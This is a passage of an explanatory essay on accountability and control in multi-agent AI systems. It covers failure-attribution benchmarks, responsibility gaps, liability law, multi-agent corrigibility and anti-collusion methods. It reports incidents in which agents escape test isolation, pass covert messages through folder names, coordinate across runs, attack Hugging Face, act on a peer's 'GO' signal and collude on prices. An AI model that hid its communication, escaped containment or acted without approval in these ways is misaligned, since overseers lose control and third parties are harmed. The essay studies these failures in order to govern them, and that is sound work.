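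In one scenario, a robot crosses a group of pedestrians. The robot and one pedestrian each block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. Removing only one blocker changes nothing, so each has an individual score of zero, like each robot at the fuse. Their joint effect appears in the group score. The researchers' algorithm then ranks the agents, starting with those that restrict someone, whether alone or only in combination, followed by those whose effect appears once the earlier ones are removed.

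The measure requires everyone's positions and actions, plus rules for predicting which moves are safe. With eight agents there are up to 127 groups to check for each affected agent, and every additional agent roughly doubles that number. The results also depend on which behaviour the investigator treats as expected. If people were expected to keep walking, a pedestrian who stopped could be counted as blocking the way. The measure treats an agent that restricts someone's movement as causally responsible for where that person goes, which is useful after a collision but doesn't establish that anyone did wrong.

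*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines causal equations with Shapley values for multi-agent reinforcement learning in general. To save time, it samples only some of the possible groups of agents. Weinberg reports an average of 0.79 seconds per dataset on an ordinary processor, across four simulated scenarios. As evidence of accuracy, the paper cites an average attribution score of 5.07, varying by less than 0.05. But the size of a score doesn't show whether it is correct, and a method can give the same wrong answer every time. A better test would check whether the method finds causes of failure that the researchers had planted.

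### Finding the faulty step in a team of language models

Developers of language-model teams face a more practical version of the problem when a run fails and they need to know what to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, each labelled with a responsible agent and a decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting both it and the later steps would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

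Three experts spent 23 to 31 hours each on the labels and were unsure about 15–30% of them. The researchers then had language models search the logs by reading each one whole, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly halving the part left to search. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

Results had improved considerably by late 2026. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, present a method that starts from the team's final answer and works backwards. It follows assignments from one agent to another, along with distinctive numbers and phrases that reappear in later steps. A language model then receives the selected steps in detail and an outline of the rest, and names the decisive error in a single call. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, instead trained a small model with 9 billion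 parameters together with the software around it. The highest scores in these two papers' comparisons are:

| Benchmark | Type of failure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural failures, mostly short | 69.6% | 46.7% |
| Who&When Pro | Successful runs with an error added | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| TraceElephant | Natural failures with full logs | 70.8% | 38.4% |
| LongRCA | Long runs, 156 steps on average | 54.2% | 23.6% |

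No single system achieved all of these scores. Luo and colleagues' method had the best step scores on Who&When and LongRCA, but its lead on Who&When was only four cases out of 184. Its clearer advantage was that it used 66–90% less text than the most accurate rival in each of the main tests. On Who&When, the models also received the correct answer to the original task, which developers often have during testing but rarely after deployment. On LongRCA they did not, and the best method located the error to within five steps only 36% of the time.

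The high step score on Who&When Pro probably reflects how its developers made the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), they added a controlled error to each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed. This is strong evidence that the labelled errors caused the failures, but a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even in Who&When Pro, some failures have more than one acceptable answer.

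Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that many failures are hard to trace because the logs are incomplete. The Who&When benchmark records what the agents produced but omits much of what they received. The researchers judged that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, covers 220 failures and also records the agents' inputs and the system's configuration. When they removed this extra information, one method's accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the responsible agent and from 30% to 17% in identifying the faulty step. A company that logs only its agents' messages may still find the right agent fairly often, but it will struggle to find the faulty step.

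The benchmarks also define the agent at fault differently. TraceElephant blames the agent responsible for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a checking agent should have caught a mistake and didn't, it blames the checker. Suppose three agents each make one mistake in turn, and any two of the mistakes are enough to ruin the result. Read literally, Who&When's definition blames the first agent, because it assumes that the later steps would have been correct once the first was fixed. TraceElephant's definition blames the second, whose mistake made failure certain. Neither definition blames the third agent, although its mistake would have mattered if one of the other two had got its step right.

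### Reading a log and rerunning the system

Most of these methods use a log to estimate what a correction would have done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished log is not enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. In their example, from a benchmark of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure alone does not show a particular weakness in how agents treat such responses.

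One proposal is to restore the system to its state just before the suspected cause, change only that part of the history and let the agent continue. The TraceElephant researchers tried a similar method, rerunning the system to test suspected steps. This raised accuracy in identifying the responsible step from 30.3% to 33.3%, a modest gain for the additional work.

A rerun can also mislead if the restored state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each state with a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence, and once the researchers saved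 it too, all 24 matched the original run. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the error, and so would comparing final scores, which were the same in every case.

Exact reruns may be impossible with a model that another company hosts, because its replies can vary even at fixed settings. An investigator can instead run the system many times with and without a particular instruction and compare how often each version fails. This can show that the instruction makes failure more likely, but it leaves some doubt about whether the instruction caused the failure under investigation.

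### Responsibility gaps and many hands

Even a perfect causal account would trace the outcome only to agents, which cannot pay for a freezer of vaccines. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody to hold responsible. People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. Both conditions are weaker when a machine changes its own rules through experience. It may then be unfair to blame the maker or operator, and it makes no sense to blame the machine.

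In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Many people have some control and each can blame the others, whereas in Matthias's case no person had enough control. A group of learning agents from several companies can have both problems. George and colleagues use "responsibility gap" in a sense closer to Thompson's, for cases in which a group is responsible but no member is. A better causal measure can help with that kind of gap because it identifies contributions that the but-for test misses. It does not help with Matthias's gap, which concerns what people could foresee and control.

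The main reply to Matthias is that people chose to build and release the system. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether machine learning creates a responsibility gap depends on how people design the technology and what duties they attach to it. A company that cannot predict how its agents will behave can still decide where they run, what they can access and who can stop them.

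This reply gives a strong reason to make the company explain what happened and compensate the victims. But whether the company also deserves blame depends on what it knew, or should have known, when it made those choices.

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it knew before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the robots' owner saw a 2% chance of a blown fuse for which its robot's degree of responsibility would be ½, the owner's degree of blame would be 0.01.

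A court might ask instead what the owner should have known. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 relative to what the doctor knew, but high relative to what a check of the medical literature would have revealed. Similarly, OpenAI's staff had come across its agents' messages twice before the attack on Hugging Face, so the argument that the agents' behaviour was unpredictable was much weaker in July than it would have been in May.

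### Holding the group responsible

Another response is to hold the group itself responsible. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right, because their decisions cannot be reduced to those of their members. Suppose three reviewing agents may approve a software release only if the program is both tested and secure:

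| | Tested? | Secure? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on each condition and then applies the rule, it releases the program, although two of its three members would have refused. If it votes directly on the release, it refuses. An investigator therefore has to examine the voting procedure as well as the members' views.

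List and Pettit hold that a group can be responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the options and has enough control to act on its judgement. A well-organised company can meet these conditions. List and Pettit also insist that a group's responsibility does not excuse the individuals who acted for it or designed it.

A temporary swarm of software agents is a much weaker candidate for being held responsible as a group. The one that attacked Hugging Face had no settled procedure for making decisions, and its leading coordinators changed within days. It also had no money to pay damages, and it would not have lasted long enough for a penalty to change its behaviour. In the three-reviewer example, the person or company that chose the voting rule is easier to hold to account than the group of agents.

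### When several owners' agents cause one harm

Courts have mostly applied existing law to AI systems. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and how much others were at fault.

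Those disputes become harder when there are several deployers. Suppose a different company owns each of the three charging robots. In a negligence case, the clinic must first show that a company failed to take reasonable care. This may be difficult, because one robot charging alone is harmless. It would be much easier if the clinic had put up a sign limiting the room to one robot at a time.

The companies probably could not avoid liability just because no single robot was a but-for cause, at least in the United States. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, gives an almost identical example. Three people carelessly lean on a parked car and it rolls off a mountain, though any two of them would have been enough to push it. The *Restatement* treats all three as causes. The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test gives the same result.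 Under this test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the test with his own definition of a cause.

In *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948, two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and one of them hit a companion, who could not prove which. The court held each hunter liable unless he could show that the shot was not his. A similar rule could help someone harmed by one of two companies' agents when the logs do not show which, but only if both companies had been careless.

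The rules for dividing damages vary. Under joint and several liability, a company that has paid the victim in full must recover the others' shares itself. Some American states instead limit each defendant's liability to its own share. California applies joint and several liability to financial losses, but limits each defendant to its own share for harms such as pain and suffering. American courts generally set the shares by comparing how careless each party was and how closely its conduct was connected to the harm. A Shapley value could help a court assess that connection, but it does not measure carelessness.

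New European Union rules on defective products impose liability without proof of carelessness. They cover software and apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

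These rules still require at least one defective product, so a claim under them may fail if every agent was reasonably safe and nobody could have foreseen the interaction. They protect individuals and exclude property used only for business, so the clinic could not use them to claim for its vaccines. It would have to rely on negligence or on its contracts with the robots' owners.

Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Companies that share a platform can agree in advance on who keeps which logs and who pays for a failure that nobody can trace to its source.

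## Controlling collective behaviour

Agreeing in advance who is liable for a failure does not prevent the failure, and neither does checking each agent separately. Anderson describes a case, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a hacking group used Claude for cyber espionage. One agent split the work into harmless-looking subtasks and passed them to other agents. An agent that received a single subtask had little reason to refuse it.

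Reid and colleagues argue that organisations should govern the whole system of interacting agents, because some failures cannot be broken down into the failures of individual agents. Even an agent's willingness to wait for human approval, which seems to be an individual trait, can disappear in a group.

### Waiting for approval

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In a standard model, the off-switch game, an agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while a human decides whether it may act. Acting has value u and switching off has value 0. The agent is unsure of u, while the human knows u but sometimes makes mistakes, approving the action with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 only 73% of the time.

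The agent counts as corrigible if it expects to earn at least as much by waiting as by acting or switching itself off. If its beliefs about u are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², this holds exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. An agent that is confident enough in its action does not wait, because the human might wrongly block it.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extend the model to groups. They call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and no equilibrium without random choices includes an agent that would rather act or switch off than wait.

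In their example, two countries' AI systems have both detected a threat to undersea cables. The first number in each cell is system A's payoff.

| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **A is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A earns 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so A is individually corrigible, and so is B. But if B acts, A earns 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. "Both act" is therefore an equilibrium, and the group is not corrigible. "Both wait" is also an equilibrium, so such a group can fail, but won't necessarily. If A expects B either to act or to wait, A does better by acting only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to act.

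The two countries are rivals, but Agrawal and colleagues' formal results concern agents that share one payoff with the human. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group. A small bonus for acting together can make the group incorrigible. Suppose σ and β are both 1, so an agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 waits when alone. If the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, an agent whose partner is already acting expects to add 0.55, so it acts without approval. When both agents have these beliefs, "both act" is again an equilibrium.

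In this version the problem depends on human error, because waiting would never be worse if the human always chose the best option. The analysis also assumes that two agents each choose once, simultaneously, and that each knows the other's fixed beliefs. It cannot show how often real groups would fail. Earlier, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) studied simpler cases in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, including what an agent facing an adversary must believe about the human to keep asking for supervision.

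### What agents learn in training

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has had more of its graders assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. They reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which addresses the impossible tasks that led to most of the problems. OpenAI is also building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to stay within their permissions even after finding passwords or meeting persuasive peers. Its August account gives no measurements of how well this works.

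*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which obeys anyone. The agent that resumed its attack when another posted "GO" was submissive. But agents that distrusted every message from a peer could miss useful warnings, such as the veto that stopped an agent from emailing a dataset's owner, which also came from a peer with no authority. It may be safer to teach agents that a peer's message can be a reason to stop and check but never permission to go ahead, although a hostile agent could then block others' work with false warnings.

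Another option is to keep changing which agents interact. Re-matching pricing programs usually lowers their prices, so repeated changes of partner may make it harder for them to settle on high ones. The changes would have to continue for as long as the programs learn, because re-matched programs can soon learn to keep prices high again. Changing partners could also disrupt useful conventions, such as keeping right in a corridor, unless the whole population shares them.

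Changing an agent's partners achieves little if they all respond in similar ways. Reid and colleagues suggest using a mix of different models, but they also cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

### Removing the threat of a price war

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, present CURB, a method that discourages pricing programs from learning to punish price cuts. It compares how a seller prices after its rival has cut its price and after it has not. The measure is the total variation distance:

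TV = ½ Σₐ |P(a | rival cut) − P(a | rival did not cut)|

where P(a | …) is the probability that the seller charges price a. The program then learns from its profit minus λ × TV, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a seller charges a high price 90% of the time if its rival kept its price up, but only 20% of the time if the rival cut it, and otherwise charges a low price. TV is then ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7, so with λ = 0.2 the seller loses 0.14 per period. That is more than the roughly 0.12 each firm gains in Calvano and colleagues' market when both move from the competitive to the monopoly price.

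The penalty does not apply to two sellers that always charge the monopoly price, because they never react to each other. CURB therefore also gives each program invented experiences in which it cuts its price and its rival does not retaliate.

With two sellers in that market, the profit gain fell from 0.88 to 0.003. The penalty alone reduced the gain only partly, and the invented experiences alone had little effect. With three sellers, λ had to rise from 0.2 to 0.5 to bring the gain close to zero. CURB also worked when sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and it substantially reduced collusion between neural-network sellers.

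Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, with two sellers and a large enough penalty, threats of punishment cannot sustain high prices once learning has settled. The proof does not cover the invented experiences. CURB also targets only one cause of high prices. The programs that Baek and colleagues studied ignored their competitors' prices, so they would never incur the penalty.

Using CURB in a real market would be harder. The invented experiences contain the exact profit for each pair of prices, which a real seller would not know. A seller also has no commercial reason to install software that lowers its own profits, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

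### Keeping track of delegated work

*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different failure, in which one language-model agent passes work to another and neither makes sure it gets done. The mechanism gives each delegated task a commitment that records the requested result, permissions, budget and test for completion. An agent that accepts a task must carry it out and report problems. The agent that delegated it must keep checking, step in when something fails and find a replacement if necessary. If the second agent delegates part of the work to a third, it takes on the same duties as the first for that part. Software rules prevent agents from taking steps out of order, such as starting before both sides have agreed.

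The researchers tested this on Claw-Eval, a set of tasks that involve several online services and deliberate faults. They divided the tools among the agents so that no agent could finish a task alone. Teams running GPT-5.4 scored 72.8, compared with 66.5 for the best alternative, and teams running the small model Qwen3-4B scored 63.0, compared with 44.3. When the delegating agent had no explicit duties, the GPT-5.4 teams' score fell to 60.4.

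Nguyen and colleagues also report a "responsibility" score of 82.8, about ten points above the next best system. The score averages four figures: how often agents reported a tool failure (100%), changed course afterwards (99%) and succeeded by doing so (67%), plus the task completion score (65.4%). It measures reliability more than respect for rules. It also correlates closely with task performance, partly because task completion is included in the average.

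The monitoring part of the mechanism also helped a version of Qwen3-4B recognise harmful behaviour in records of agents' actions. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 25.5 to 73.8 out of 100, but about a third of the records it flagged were harmless.

The extra messages take time, and several other systems were faster in small teams. Nguyen and colleagues warn that more autonomous coordination could reduce direct human oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had assignments, vetoes and owners for shared files. They might have carried out the attack more efficiently if they had kept their commitments better.

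### Correcting a system while it runs

Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, combines logging, attribution and correction in one system. Each action leaves a 40-byte record with the agent's reward and digital fingerprints of what it observed and did. A detector watches for a lasting rise in rule-breaking. After an alarm, the system estimates from statistical links between records which agents contributed most, then steps up its response:

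- It subtracts a penalty from the agents' rewards.
- It gives repeat offenders a software patch that blocks the forbidden action.
- If it suspects collusion, it weakens the link between two agents in proportion to the product of their responsibility scores. Scores of 0.5 and 0.4 would weaken the link by 20%.
- After three separate alarms within five minutes, it freezes learning and alerts a person.

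Alqithami tested a simplified version in 87,480 simulated runs of two games, in which agents shared a limited resource or contributed to a common fund. Rule-breaking meant taking too much or contributing too little. The system reduced rule-breaking in 96% of the settings, by a median of 11.9%, without lowering the agents' total reward. The reduction was smaller in larger groups. With 500 agents, it was 1.5%, or 4.1% when 5% of the agents were hostile.

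These gains are modest; in one standard setting with 50 agents, the violation rate fell from 75.4% to 62.6%. Patches alone did just as well, while penalties alone had no effect. A fixed limit that blocked excessive requests eliminated violations and produced a higher total reward. If designers can define the forbidden action in advance, blocking it is simpler and more effective than tracing who did it. Tracing should be more useful against patterns that no single action reveals, but the violations in both games were individual acts.

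Attribution worked better. When a tenth of the agents were hostile, the system ranked a hostile agent as most responsible in 97% of the cases where it produced a score. Detection took a median of 71 steps in 2,000-step runs.

At 100 records of 40 bytes per step, the log for 100 agents over a million steps would take up at least 4 GB, which is still cheap to store but well above Alqithami's estimate of about 492 MB. The simulations used a plain log instead of the tamper-evident one in the design, so they did not test whether hostile agents could falsify it.

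### Identities, logs and shared channels

An investigator or a supervising program must be able to tell agents apart. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing live agents for *Agents of Chaos* and found that impostors could exploit weak identity checks and that unsafe practices spread between agents. Accounts do not reliably identify agents either. Anderson describes findings by the UK AI Security Institute that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

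A useful identity for a running agent would link it to its owner, its permissions and the agent that started it. Reid and colleagues say that an agent that starts others should generally pass on only some of its own permissions. They call identities, logs and shared records "foundational" controls because other controls depend on them. They also recommend logging both each message and how an agent interpreted it, and labelling shared files to show whether anyone has verified them.

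Restricting what agents can send each other can prevent simple mistakes. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney without saying where the traveller is. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the chatbot had used a form with fixed fields, the blank departure airport would have prompted a question.

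Forms do not close a channel completely. OpenAI's agents wrote messages in folder names, and any other text that one agent can write and another can read could also carry messages. OpenAI has therefore isolated its test computers more strongly from each other and separated riskier work from the internet, so that one compromised service does not open a path to the rest. Its earlier isolation had passed testing before agents combined several unknown flaws to escape.

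OpenAI now also requires automated monitoring of agents' chains of thought whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. They may give less warning of future incidents, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this one.

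### The power to stop a group

An alert is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff advised that the evaluation could continue despite an alert. The company has since been writing clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

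An agent that resubmits a request 30 times a second, as some did in Anthropic's experiments, could send 54,000 requests in the thirty minutes before the pause. OpenAI aims eventually to shut down severe cases automatically, which would be faster but would also let a false alarm halt legitimate work.

To stop collective behaviour reliably, people must also stop the agents themselves. Erasing the first message board did not stop OpenAI's agents from communicating, because new agents soon built another. Stopping the agents requires a current list of them, including any that they have started. Nguyen and colleagues' mechanism could help, because ending one commitment also closes or releases the commitments that support it.

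OpenAI's new safeguards have delayed its research, though the company has not said how much they cost. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to safety and security work. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold.

### One owner or several

OpenAI could take these steps because it controlled every agent and the computers they ran on. The options narrow when agents have several owners, as the three tiers in Reid and colleagues' framework make clear:

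| Measure | One owner | Several owners with shared rules | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain or patch agents | The owner, or its model supplier | Each owner, for its own agents | Each owner, for its own agents |
| Identify agents | The owner | The platform or a shared register | Nobody, unless owners adopt a common standard |
| Combine the logs | The owner | The owners together, if their agreement allows it | Usually nobody |
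| Stop the whole group | The owner | The owners together; the platform can close its own channels | Nobody |

A company's system can end up in a different tier from the one the company planned for. For example, a customer-service system with one owner becomes part of a system with more than one owner when a customer sends an agent to deal with it. However, industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 described few deliberate links between agents, even inside one company, so advice on shared governance is still based on little practical experience.

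Collective behaviour can be harder to control when the systems have different owners, as with the two countries' cyber-defence systems. If each system lost more than 1 point for acting without approval, it would do better to wait, whatever the other did. A single owner could build that penalty into both systems, but two rival countries would need a treaty and a way to check each other's compliance.

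On the open internet, control also depends on companies that run neither the agents nor the models. The testers of Mythos 5 could end their runs, but only GitHub could close the accounts and repositories that the agents had used to coordinate. Reid and colleagues expect governance at this level to come from voluntary standards and shared public infrastructure. Until then, they expect organisations to check and contain each interaction.

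### Costs to cooperation, privacy and openness

Measures against collusion can also weaken useful cooperation. Competing sellers normally respond to each other's price cuts, and CURB penalises some of these responses too. Sivachandran and Paleja point out that a designer can target only harmful coordination by choosing which actions count as defection, but the designer must then be able to recognise such coordination in advance.

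Closing channels involves a similar trade-off. A private channel helped Anthropic's simulated sellers collude, but a single beep helped the two rescuers find the victim. Owners could leave channels open and log the messages, which would preserve the benefit but rely on someone noticing misuse in time. Penalties can also make agents too cautious, as Alqithami acknowledges.

Logs also raise a privacy problem, because a complete record of what a personal assistant reads and buys is a record of its user's life. Alqithami's design reduces the risk by storing fingerprints of the data under pseudonyms, with a separate table of real identities that regulators could consult. But a fingerprint can only confirm that a copy of the data is genuine, so investigators cannot recover what the agent observed unless someone has kept a copy.

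Compulsory identities could also exclude volunteers and small developers, and a determined attacker would steal an identity or operate without one. It seems more practical to require identification for particular actions than for every agent. A bank could insist on knowing who is responsible for an agent before accepting a payment order from it, while a public library could let anonymous agents search its catalogue.
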